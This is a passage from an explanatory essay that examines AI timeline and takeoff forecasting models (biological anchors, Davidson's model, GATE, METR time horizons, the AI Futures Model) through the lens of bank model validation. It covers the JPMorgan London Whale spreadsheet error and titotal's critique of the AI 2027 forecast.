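She also adjusted her estimates to account for the fact that no one had yet built transformative AI. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million to train. She reasoned that if that much computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would have built it already. She therefore removed all probability below 10²³ FLOP and reduced it on a sliding scale between 10²³ and 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's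 distribution and 10% of the short-horizon network's, but barely changed the other distributions.

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford this much computation. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that spending would then double every two years until it approached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, with a limit on how far it could fall. Algorithmic progress was assumed to halve the computation required roughly every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor.

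Under these assumptions, spending grows 181-fold between 2025 and 2040, and the price of computation falls by a factor of 64. If better algorithms halve the computation required every 2.5 years, they contribute another factor of 64. Effective compute in the largest run therefore grows about 740,000-fold, which is more than the 100,000-fold gap between the short-horizon and long-horizon networks in the table.

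The probability that transformative AI is affordable by year *y* is then a weighted sum over the six anchors:

P(y) = Σ wᵢ × P(requirement under anchor i ≤ effective compute affordable in year y)

Here wᵢ is the weight on anchor *i*. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if none of the anchors was right, so the probability of arrival by 2100 cannot exceed 90%. The resulting probabilities were about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

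Cotra based the scaling exponent on experiments with neural networks, and the trend in algorithmic efficiency on a study of image recognition that found a 44-fold gain over several years. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can directly improve their score on an image test but cannot yet do the same for transformative AI. She used her own judgement to set the anchors' weights, the horizon lengths and the limits on future trends.

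In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar tested how much the affordability half of the model matters. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Their median forecasts implied that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years after 2024, and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. Using those inputs while keeping Cotra's anchors moved the model's median date from about 2050 to about 2090. The spending forecasts accounted for more of this shift than any other input.

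In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, mainly because she had lowered the level of capability she required. In 2020 she had pictured an AI that could do almost any remote job, particularly in science. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers could quickly develop the remaining capabilities. She also thought AI research would suit short training horizons, since machine learning experiments often give a clear score quickly.

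Her report is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, credits it with anticipating the current AI boom but no longer considers a date around the 2050s plausible. Later modellers have kept much of the report's structure.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's model gives a date for one milestone. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate 100%. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020, so a task that employers spent $10 billion on counted ten times as much as one they spent $1 billion on.

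Davidson divided the question into a distance and a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the AI that can do everything than the AI that can do a fifth of it. The speed is how fast effective compute grows in the meantime. If the distance were 10,000-fold and growth stayed at tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years. But if AI's contribution to research raised growth to 20-fold in the second year and 50-fold in the third, it would last only three, since 10 × 20 × 50 = 10,000. (These are invented figures.)

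Most of the model is about the speed. Davidson split AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks. As effective compute rises, AI takes over more of them, and the people who used to do them can concentrate on the rest. The remaining tasks limit the gain until AI can do those too. If researchers spend equal time on ten tasks and AI does five of them instantly, the researchers can at most double their output.

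The model then converts research effort into better software with a semi-endogenous growth equation, which economists use for technological progress in general. A standard form is:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. A value of λ below 1 means that doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, a research team of fixed size progresses half as fast once A has quadrupled.

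Suppose that AI does all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). With the same values as before, that is A^0.5, so the growth rate doubles each time A quadruples. Progress accelerates without any new chips, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. With β = 1.5, the exponent is −0.5 and progress slows down. In this simple version, progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Acceleration is harder if research also needs computing power for experiments and the supply of chips is fixed.

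Davidson's central estimate was about three years from 20% to 100% automation. According to Astral Codex Ten's review of the report, he expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The same settings gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. Davidson took the amount of computation needed for AGI from the biological anchors approach, so his model inherited Cotra's uncertainty about it. He also couldn't estimate the gap between 20% and 100% from data, because no AI had yet automated 20% of cognitive work.

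### GATE and the wider economy

Cotra drew a curve for the growth in spending and used it as an input to her model. Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, calculates spending as part of the simulation. GATE stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where "endogenous" means calculated within the model.

GATE combines a model of AI development with a model of economic growth. Each year the simulated economy divides its output between consumption and investment. Some of the investment pays for chips and AI research. This raises effective compute, so AI can do more kinds of work, which increases output and leaves more to invest. Investment depends on the expected return, so it can rise well before AI has automated most work if the simulated decision-maker foresees that automation.

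As a hypothetical example, an economy that produces $100 trillion a year might invest 1% of it, or $1 trillion, in AI. If automation then raises output by a fifth and the better prospects raise AI's share to 3%, AI investment becomes $3.6 trillion. Most of that increase comes from the higher share. GATE also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive. In the real world, these would include the premium a company pays to build a chip factory or power station quickly.

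The AI side of GATE resembles Davidson's model. According to the AI Futures Project, both models use the biological anchors method to set the requirement for AGI, split research into tasks, and estimate the gap in effective compute between 20% and full automation. GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034. Both models continue past full automation, but Davidson and Epoch AI did not design them to be reliable there.

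Past economic data provide some basis for GATE's estimates of how research effort and investment affect growth. There is much less evidence about how much computation would be needed to automate all work, or how investors would behave if they believed full automation was about to happen.

### METR's time horizon

By 2025 forecasters could use METR's time horizon as an alternative to comparisons with the brain. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. For example, an AI with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, regardless of how long the AI itself takes.

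METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on them. It then runs an AI on the same tasks many times and fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the probability of success for a task of length *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The slope, *k*, determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *k* is 1, an AI has an 80% chance of success on one-hour tasks and a 20% chance on sixteen-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon.

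METR found that time horizons had grown roughly exponentially with calendar time, which makes a simple timeline model possible. If the horizon is now four hours and doubles every six months, it will reach a month of work in 2.7 years and a century of work in 7.8 years. Either could plausibly be the threshold for automating a company's coding. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough, or whether the horizon would need to be a hundred years.

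The measure becomes less reliable at the top of its range. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection take 20 hours and an AI completes 80% of them. Its 50% horizon is then longer than any task in the collection, and the estimate depends on the slope, *k*. The formula gives a horizon of 40 hours if *k* is 2, but 320 hours if *k* is 0.5. When an AI rarely fails, METR has few failures from which to estimate the slope. METR could add longer tasks, but these are expensive because someone has to design them and pay skilled people to spend weeks on each one. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027, just when forecasters most needed to know whether the trend was speeding up.

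Kokotajlo also raised two smaller problems. As he understood it, the people who set the times for the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those who did the shorter ones, so an hour does not mean quite the same thing across the scale. And an AI that improves only on short tasks, and gets no worse on the rest, can end up with a shorter measured horizon, because the best-fitting curve may become steeper and its midpoint may move down. He guessed that neither problem makes much difference in practice.

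### The AI Futures Model

The AIFM, which replaced the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, uses METR's measure to set the threshold and a model of AI research to calculate how quickly AI reaches it. The AIFM uses the same formulas throughout, but its builders describe it in three stages.

**Automating coding.** The modellers start with METR's trend and choose the time horizon that they think an Automated Coder (AC) would need. They then relate time horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time, and work out how much effective compute the chosen horizon requires. AC arrives when the leading AI project reaches that amount. If chip supplies ran short, for instance, effective compute would grow more slowly and AC would come later in the AIFM, whereas on a calendar trend the horizon would keep doubling on schedule.

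In the model, an AC is an AI that, if brought back to the present and run on up to 5% of a project's computing power, would be as productive by itself as all of the project's human coders working without AI.

Its builders prefer a trend that curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. They argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so its time horizon must become infinite at some finite date, which an exponential trend never does. If the four-hour horizon again takes six months to double at first, but each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a month of work in 2.2 years and a century of work in 4.0, and becomes infinite after five. The first two dates are less than two years apart, so the choice of threshold matters much less than it did before, while the choice of curve matters more. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged,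 a purely exponential trend delayed AC by five years, to 2034. An exponential trend with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, gave 2030.

**Automating research taste.** An AC makes it quicker to carry out experiments, but someone still has to decide which ones to run and what to learn from them. In simplified form:

research effort = experiments completed × average value of an experiment

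Coding ability affects how many experiments a project can run, and research taste affects how valuable they are. Suppose a project has enough coders to run 100 experiments a week and enough chips to run 200. Unlimited coding could at most double its output. An AI that chooses experiments three times as valuable would then triple that output without more chips. The time from AC to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste already is when AC arrives, and how fast that taste improves.

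During takeoff, which follows SAR, people no longer limit the pace. Better AI researchers find better algorithms, which produce better AI researchers, but good ideas also become harder to find. The modellers ask whether improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling of AI's uplift to research take less time than the last, which they call a taste-only singularity.

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months. If each later one instead takes 20% longer than the one before, they take about 45 months. In the median case of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, each doubling takes 20% longer, so there is no taste-only singularity. But doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% each took at most 70% as long as the one before. The full model also includes growing supplies of chips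 and further improvements in coding, so takeoff is faster than these figures alone imply. Some simulations go from SAR to artificial superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration stops and superintelligence arrives only once there are more chips.

Which of these happens depends on three quantities: how much more valuable the best researchers' experiments are than a median researcher's, how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast ideas become harder to find. The modellers had no direct record of AI's research taste to fit a curve to, so they estimated its rate of improvement from how quickly AI had passed through the range of human performance on various other measures.

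The model's inputs also include projections of the leading project's computing power and staff, which start from real figures. The time horizon needed for AC and the step from research ability to general ability are both judgements. The modellers need that step for their last two milestones and describe it as very rough. They assume that data improves in proportion to algorithms instead of modelling it separately. They also leave out the possibility that AI will automate chip design, chip manufacturing and the rest of the economy.

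Because of such omissions, the builders adjust the model's output by hand, which banks call an overlay. Kokotajlo's settings gave a median of 2029 for AC, and he moved it to 2030. Eli Lifland's settings gave a 43% chance that takeoff from AC to superintelligence would last less than three years, and he raised it to 60%, largely because the model leaves out the automation of hardware and the wider economy. A published AIFM forecast can be either the simulation's result or the forecaster's own view, and the two may be more than a year apart.

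Each of the four models produces precise numbers from at least one step that nobody has been able to measure:

| Model | What it estimates | Main inputs | Central result when published | Least measured step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | When developers can afford to train transformative AI | Brain comparisons, spending, prices, algorithmic progress | 2052, rounded to 2050 | Effective horizon length and the choice of anchor |
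| Davidson's takeoff model (2023) | Time from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks | Compute needed for AGI, share of tasks automated, returns to research | About 3 years, with AGI in 2040 | Effective compute between 20% and 100% automation |
| GATE (2025) | AI automation and economic growth together | Compute needed for AGI, investment, returns to research | AGI in 2034 | Compute needed to automate all tasks |
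| AIFM (December 2025) | Dates of AC and SAR, and the speed of takeoff | Time horizons, computing power, staff, research taste | AC in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or late 2030 (Lifland), before overlays | Time horizon needed for AC, and how fast research taste improves |

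## Examining assumptions, parameters and code

A bank validator reviewing one of these AI models would probably start with the step least supported by measurement and ask why the developers chose the value they did. This is a question of conceptual soundness. The validator must also check the implementation, meaning whether the code performs the calculation the developers describe. A risk model that JPMorgan Chase used in 2012 had serious implementation errors. In 2025 an outside physicist found both kinds of problem in the timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*.

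### What a validator does

Validators usually begin by listing a model's choices and the developers' reason for each. For the home-loan model in the earlier example, they would ask why the developers used fifteen years of data, why they left out interest rates, and why they assumed that each extra point of unemployment adds the same number of defaults. The reason may be a statistical test, an economic argument or a guess. A guess can be acceptable if the developers disclose it to users. The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance also suggests testing a model on data not used to build it, including data from a different period, and trying alternative assumptions.

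Validators then run a sensitivity test, changing one input or parameter at a time to see how far the result moves. This shows where to spend their effort, because a parameter that can double the result needs much more evidence than one that barely affects it. The test should cover the full range of plausible values. If the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10, testing only from 4 to 6 will make the model look more stable than it is.

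Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Suppose, using invented figures, that the home-loan model predicts a default rate of 2%, rising to 3% with higher unemployment, 4% with lower house prices, and 5% with both, because it adds the two effects. In reality, a borrower who loses a job can often sell the house and repay the loan, but not if the house is worth less than the loan, so the true rate with both might be 9%. A validator would notice that the model lacks this interaction only by changing both inputs at once, which the 2011 US guidance recommended for this reason.

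Another useful test is to run the model on extreme inputs. If it predicts that 110% of loans will default when unemployment is 40%, the formula has the wrong functional form. This matters even though 40% unemployment is very unlikely, because the same formula may already be inaccurate at 12%. The test is especially relevant to Monte Carlo simulations, which routinely draw unusual combinations of values.

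A second person can check the implementation by rewriting the calculation from the documentation, without copying the original code, and running both versions on the same inputs. If the answers differ, one version has a bug or the documentation is incomplete. If they agree, the code probably does what its developers say, though the theory may still be wrong. Working out a few cases by hand takes less effort. Validators also read the code for undocumented steps and trace published figures and graphs back to the runs that produced them.

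### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost more than $6 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The press nicknamed the trader behind the largest positions the London Whale. A management task force published its investigation in January 2013, and a board committee agreed with its substance, according to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013). The U.S. Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) combines the task force's findings with emails, recorded calls and interviews.

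In January 2012 the office had a limit of $95 million on its one-day VaR at 95% confidence. It exceeded that limit on 16 January. It also pushed the whole bank over a separate $125 million limit for four days in a row. Senior managers raised the bank's limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time they expected the office to have a new VaR model. The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model on 30 January. For 27 January, the first day it covered, the new model gave a VaR of $66 million, compared with $132 million from the old one.

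The argument for replacing the old model was reasonable. Losses should exceed a 95% VaR on about 12 or 13 trading days a year, but Patrick Hagan, the analyst who built the new model, told the Senate's investigators that losses had not exceeded the old model's figure once in the previous year. That suggested the old model overstated the risk, but it did not show what was wrong with that model or that the new one was right. Hagan had never designed a VaR model before and said he felt rushed. According to his own description of the new method, it would give higher figures than the old one. When it gave lower figures, he could not fully explain why, because he had never completely understood the old model.

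A validator should have stopped at that point. The bank would normally have run the two models side by side for several months and investigated any differences. According to the task force, the Model Review Group did not compare their results. It did only limited backtesting, because the office lacked the data for more.

The reviewers spotted some of the operational problems. Staff were calculating VaR by hand in spreadsheets, which the reviewers called "error prone" and told the office to automate. They then approved the model before the office had automated the process, and nobody followed up. Hagan had to enter data into several spreadsheets every trading day, which often took hours. The task force also found frequent changes to formulas and code, and a component of the model that the reviewers had never approved.

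The most famous mistake was in a single division. Kwak (2013), in *The Importance of Excel*, drew attention to it after finding the details in an appendix to the task force's report. The model used relative changes in hazard rates, which measure how likely a company is to default in the near future if it has not defaulted already. Hagan meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates:

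relative change = (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead:

spreadsheet result = (new − old) / (new + old)

The spreadsheet divided each change in the hazard rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The average is half the sum, so every relative change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rises from 2% to 3%, for example, the change of 1 percentage point should be divided by the average of 2.5%, which gives 40%. The spreadsheet divided it by the sum of 5% and gave 20%. The task force concluded, in a passage that the New Statesman reprinted, that the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR.

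The fall from $132 million to $66 million may not be due to this error alone, because the new model differed from the old one in other ways and the task force also found errors in its correlation estimates. Hagan recalled that his model typically gave results about 20% lower.

A sensitivity test could easily have missed the error. If a validator doubled every change in the hazard rates, the spreadsheet's result would double, as it should. Someone who rebuilt the formula from Hagan's description, or calculated a result by hand with hazard rates of 2% and 3%, would have found the error in minutes.

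The bank left the office's limit at $95 million, even though someone had recommended cutting it to $70 million to match the new model. With so much room under the limit, the traders expanded the portfolio from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March, measured by the net face value of its contracts. On 6 April the new model gave a VaR of $68 million, while the old one would have given $192 million. In May the bank went back to the old model after discovering that it had not implemented the new one properly (Metrick 2019, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*).

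Pressure, as well as honest mistakes, contributed to the episode. The traders wanted a lower VaR, and one of their managers told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". But the pressure would have failed if a reviewer had insisted on seeing the two models' results side by side. The error was in the sort of simple spreadsheet arithmetic that the 2026 US guidance excludes from its definition of a model, but it mattered because that arithmetic was one step in a larger model that nobody had rebuilt.

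### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. One of its five research supplements, the timelines forecast, estimated when a superhuman coder (SC) would arrive. An SC is an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

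Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the main forecasters, each chose their own parameters for two methods. The simpler method starts with METR's 80% time horizon and extends it to the length the forecaster thinks an SC would need. Lifland set that length at ten years and Jurkovic at a month and a half. The method then adds a few months for the SC to become cheap enough, and shortens the total wait to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

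The forecasters preferred the second method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine learning engineering. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds estimates of how long AI will take to close several gaps between test problems and real work. Both methods run as Monte Carlo simulations.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the pseudonym titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast. Nobody commissioned it, but it resembles a validation report. The critic questioned the authors' reasons for their choices, derived an equation that they had described only in words, ran the model backwards, and compared the write-up with the roughly 300 lines of code. The critic had no special expertise in AI and mostly did not examine the estimates that required it, such as how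 long each gap would take to close. Lifland checked a draft of the critique for factual errors.

### The accelerating curve

Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a 40–45% probability to a superexponential trend, in which every doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave 45–50% to an exponential trend and 10% to a slower one. titotal's most important finding is about the superexponential curve and can be derived with only school algebra.

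Let H₀ be the time horizon at the start, T₀ the time the first doubling takes, and *a* the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The first doubling takes T₀, the second T₀(1 − a), the third T₀(1 − a)², and so on. Adding up the first *n* doublings gives a geometric series:

t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a

Rearranging this gives (1 − a)ⁿ = 1 − at/T₀. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of doublings completed by time *t*:

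n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon after *n* doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, so:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The forecast's central values were a horizon of 15 minutes, a first doubling of 4.5 months and an *a* of 0.1, which makes the exponent about −6.58. After 24 months, the expression in brackets is 1 − 2.4/4.5, or 0.467. Raising that to the power −6.58 gives about 150, so the horizon is about 150 times 15 minutes, or about 38 hours. On an exponential trend with the same starting values, it would be about 10 hours.

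| Months from start | Exponential trend | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours, or about 5 working years |
| 44 | 220 hours | 19 billion hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The horizon becomes infinite when the expression in brackets reaches zero, at t = T₀/a, which is 45 months here. This time does not depend on H₀, so it is the same whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes, 15 hours or a nanosecond. At later dates the formula no longer gives meaningful answers. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

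A reader had already tried a similar test on the simulation, reducing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. On an exponential trend, an AI that far behind would need more than 13 extra years to catch up. On the accelerating curve, it reaches 15 minutes in 44 months, and its horizon becomes infinite one month later. Even with this absurd input, the simulation's most likely date for an SC was mid-2026. The median was 2035, since many runs used slower trends.

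Although a formula that fails at an extreme can still be a good approximation over a shorter period, this one's approach to infinity distorts results even before the horizon reaches the SC threshold, where the simulation stops using it. At 2,000 working hours a year, Lifland's ten-year threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's. The exponential trend takes 45 months to reach Jurkovic's threshold and 73 to reach Lifland's, while the accelerating curve takes 29 and 37. The threshold was the most visible disagreement between the two forecasters, but it makes a difference of only eight months on the accelerating curve. These times leave out the allowance for cost and the help that AI gives to research.

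The value of *a* mattered much more, yet the original simulation fixed it at 0.1 in every superexponential run, and no reason was given for that choice. The simulation also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes despite the error bars on METR's estimate, but that mattered far less on this curve.

The table below uses the equation to run the missing sensitivity test. It shows how many months it takes to go from a 15-minute horizon to a ten-year one. The first-doubling times are the forecast's central value and the two ends of its 80% interval.

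| Reduction in each doubling time (*a*) | First doubling 2.5 months | First doubling 4.5 months | First doubling 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 41 | 73 | 147 |
| 5% | 28 | 51 | 102 |
| 10% | 21 | 37 | 74 |
| 15% | 15 | 28 | 56 |

Halving *a* to 5% adds 14 months to the central case of 37 months, and doubling the first doubling time adds 37. Making both changes adds 65 months, more than the 51-month sum of the separate effects, because a slower start leaves more time for the weaker acceleration to matter. The results in the table range from 15 months to more than 12 years.

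Another reader noticed that mixing different curves can also make the median move earlier when the forecasters become less sure about one of them. Nearly all the superexponential runs reach SC before nearly all the others, but they make up slightly less than half of the total, so the overall median falls among the fastest exponential runs. If the forecasters widened the range of doubling times for the exponential trend, those runs would get faster and the median would move earlier. Someone who tested only the central values would not see this.

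### The reasons for the curve

One of the authors' arguments for acceleration was that companies had been releasing models sooner after finishing them, so public measurements lagged less behind internal progress. titotal pointed out that this supports the opposite conclusion. If an old model sat unreleased for seven months and a new one for one month, they were finished six months further apart than their release dates suggest, so real progress was slower than it looked. The authors agreed and said they would remove the argument.

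They also cited METR's finding that the time horizon had doubled every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months since 2019. The faster doubling could be a one-time gain from new training methods, a permanent shift to a faster exponential trend, or the start of continuous acceleration. The data covered only 11 models. To show how little could be concluded from the data, titotal fitted two different accelerating curves, each with three adjustable parameters. Both fit about equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other gave a horizon of a few months.

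The third argument was that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might take fewer new skills than going from one-hour tasks to one-week tasks, because a person who can manage a project for a month can often manage one for a year. titotal doubted that this would carry over to AI, because AI learns from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

The authors also considered whether a superhuman AI should have an infinite time horizon, but were unsure. METR measures how often an AI succeeds without comparing its success rate with a person's, so an AI whose success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer will have a finite horizon even if it is better than people at every length.

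In a later comment, titotal calculated that near its end the curve takes the time horizon from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, before counting any AI help with the research. It is hard to see what could cause this, since developers could not add much computing power or data in that time. Defenders of the curve replied that an AI attempting a longer task would also get more time for it, so an AI that can handle a thousand-year project may need little extra skill for a ten-thousand-year one. The defenders' arguments by analogy give some reason to think that doublings will eventually get easier, but no reason to choose 10% over 5% or 15%.

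### Running the model backwards

A separate multiplier represented AI's help with research. In the simulation, the speed of algorithmic progress grew exponentially from about 1.1 times its unassisted rate at the start to a much higher value when an SC arrived. The code averaged this multiplier with a constant 1, which represented progress from computing power. Without the multiplier, Lifland's original median for the second method was about four years later.

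The equation treats 2025 like any other year, so titotal ran it back to 2022. The result implied that AI research was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate, in the same supplement, was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster between 2022 and 2024. The equation would give a multiplier of 1.0 in 2022 and 1.1 in 2025 only if its final value were 1.17, which would remove almost all of the predicted speed-up.

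One reader objected that running the equation backwards was unfair. People don't use AI tools that are too weak to help, so such tools don't slow research down, and the multiplier should never have been below 1. That describes reality well, but the equation still puts the multiplier below 1 in the past, which is titotal's point. Another reader proposed a simple repair, which was to treat total progress as the sum of a human part and an AI part and let only the AI part grow exponentially. The AI part then shrinks towards zero in the past while the human part remains. This would fix the backcast and could still allow a large acceleration later, so the error did not rule out a fast forecast. It did mean that the modellers had calibrated the multiplier at one date without checking the dates before and after it.

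### Comparing the write-up with the code

The second method was supposed to start with a forecast of when AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, the authors' estimate of the best human performance. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores and assumed that it would level off at 2.0. They also tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. But all of those ceilings are above 1.5, so this sensitivity test could not show that with a lower ceiling, such as 1.4, the curve would never reach the target.

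titotal then found that the simulation code did not use the fitted curve. The date when AI would reach 1.5 came from a range that each forecaster had entered by hand. The fitted curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's interval was September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the fit had "informed" these estimates.

In the original critique, titotal wrongly said that the write-up left out the forecasters' dates for reaching this score, and called the omission a falsehood. The dates were in a table in the section on RE-Bench. titotal corrected the text and apologised, but still thought the write-up gave readers the impression that the fitted curve fed directly into the simulation. That narrower criticism is fair, and the authors agreed to make the adjustment clear.

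The forecast also contained some inconsistent assumptions. To estimate one of the gaps between tests and real work, the authors assumed the time horizon would be doubling every three months. But in the superexponential runs, the doubling time would already have fallen to just over a month by then.

A graph on the *AI 2027* website had a more basic problem. It showed time horizons rising along a smooth accelerating curve that the simulation had not produced. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the simulation used 10%. The graph also gave the latest AI system a horizon of 30 minutes when the correct figure was 15, and left out the two earliest systems in METR's data, which did not fit the curve as well. Scott Alexander, who wrote the story's text, and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its authors, later shared versions of the graph to show that new AI systems were in line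 with the forecast.

Lifland said he had drawn a simplified curve to represent the story, in which an SC arrives in March 2027. He had used 15% to make up for leaving out AI's help with research. He had planned to replace the curve with a real run of the simulation before publication but ran out of time. He later picked out the runs that reached SC in March 2027 and agreed that the graph did not represent them well. He said that with a correct graph, the newest systems would have been slightly above the forecast trend instead of right on it.

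That difference is small and would have favoured slightly earlier dates, so the authors gained little from the mistake. But people were checking new evidence against a curve the model had not produced. A bank validator who asked for the run behind the graph would have discovered that there was no such run.

### The authors' reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied publicly and paid titotal $500 under their scheme for rewarding people who find errors in their work. They admitted the graph was misleading and promised to correct it. They agreed that RE-Bench perhaps did not belong in the model, since its inclusion was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time horizons. They also promised to explain that their "exponential" runs accelerate too, once AI starts to help with research.

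Lifland had revised the model before the critique appeared, and the new version went onto the website in June without an announcement. It treated *a* as uncertain. Its median dates for an SC were 2029 and 2030 under the two methods, with a probability of roughly 25–40% by the end of 2027. It also added runs in which the trend is exponential at first and accelerates only after the time horizon passes some length. titotal saw no reason for such a delay. Lifland explained that the case for acceleration is stronger for very long tasks, because going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten.

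The authors first replied that the critique would not move their median date significantly, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that the resulting changes plausibly would. They still thought an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland put the chance at more than 10% even for someone who was sure that the time horizon had no built-in acceleration but accepted the rest of the model.

Several disagreements remained. The authors defended their ceiling for RE-Bench, and they had the better argument. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data alone, the curve levelled off at about 0.5. That estimate did not account for the well-known fact that the test's own reference solutions score 1.0.

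They also disagreed about complexity. titotal thought that 11 data points could not support a model with nine or more parameters. Lifland preferred to include every factor he thought important, even if he had to guess its size. Leaving out a factor is also a guess about its size, because a forecast that omits AI's help with research implicitly sets that help to zero. But each guessed parameter gives the forecaster another way to arrive, perhaps without noticing, at a date that already seemed right. Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent.

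The two sides also disagreed about whether a model based on so little data was worth publishing. Banks' practice supports neither side entirely on the narrower question of judgement. Under bank guidance, developers may use judgement but are expected to document it and let others test it. By that standard, the authors were entitled to enter their own dates for RE-Bench, but they should have presented these dates as their own and explained why they differed from the fitted curve.

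### Whether the AI Futures Model fixed the problem

The AIFM fixes several of these faults. It replaces the preset multiplier with a model of coding and research taste, and it has no separate RE-Bench stage. Readers can also run the AIFM and compare its output with a published curve.

However, its builders kept the accelerating trend and defend the infinite time horizon as deliberate. This position is stronger than the original forecast's, but it concerns where the curve ends and does little to establish how quickly it gets there.

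The parameter that controls this acceleration plays much the same role as *a* did in the old forecast. When Thomas Kwa of METR, who also built a simpler model, varied it, the forecast date for AC moved from 2028 to 2049. The builders found a delay of only five years when they switched Kokotajlo's settings to an exponential trend. The size of the effect therefore depends on the range tested and all the other settings, as it did in the table for the old forecast.

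If the arrival of advanced AI depends on whether longer tasks get progressively easier to master, a good model should be sensitive to that, so a large effect is not in itself a defect. A model that gave 2032 regardless would be worse. The original forecast was harder to defend because it fixed *a* at a single value, which hid the dependence.

Nobody can yet estimate the parameter well. A bank that finds its loan model highly sensitive to house prices can study past defaults, although these can be a poor guide, as they were in 2008. For the AIFM, the useful evidence would be whether doublings keep getting faster as time horizons grow to weeks and months. METR's measurements are least reliable at those lengths. The evidence could also arrive too late to help, because if the trend accelerates as the builders expect, there could be little time between a clear signal and AC.

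Validators would therefore want the AIFM's dates for several fixed values of this parameter, alongside the combined distribution. The combined distribution depends on how much probability the builders give each value, so its median can move by years when they change those probabilities, even if the data haven't changed. Separate results would let a reader who expects no acceleration find the matching date without accepting the builders' probabilities.

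## Comparing a model with challenger models

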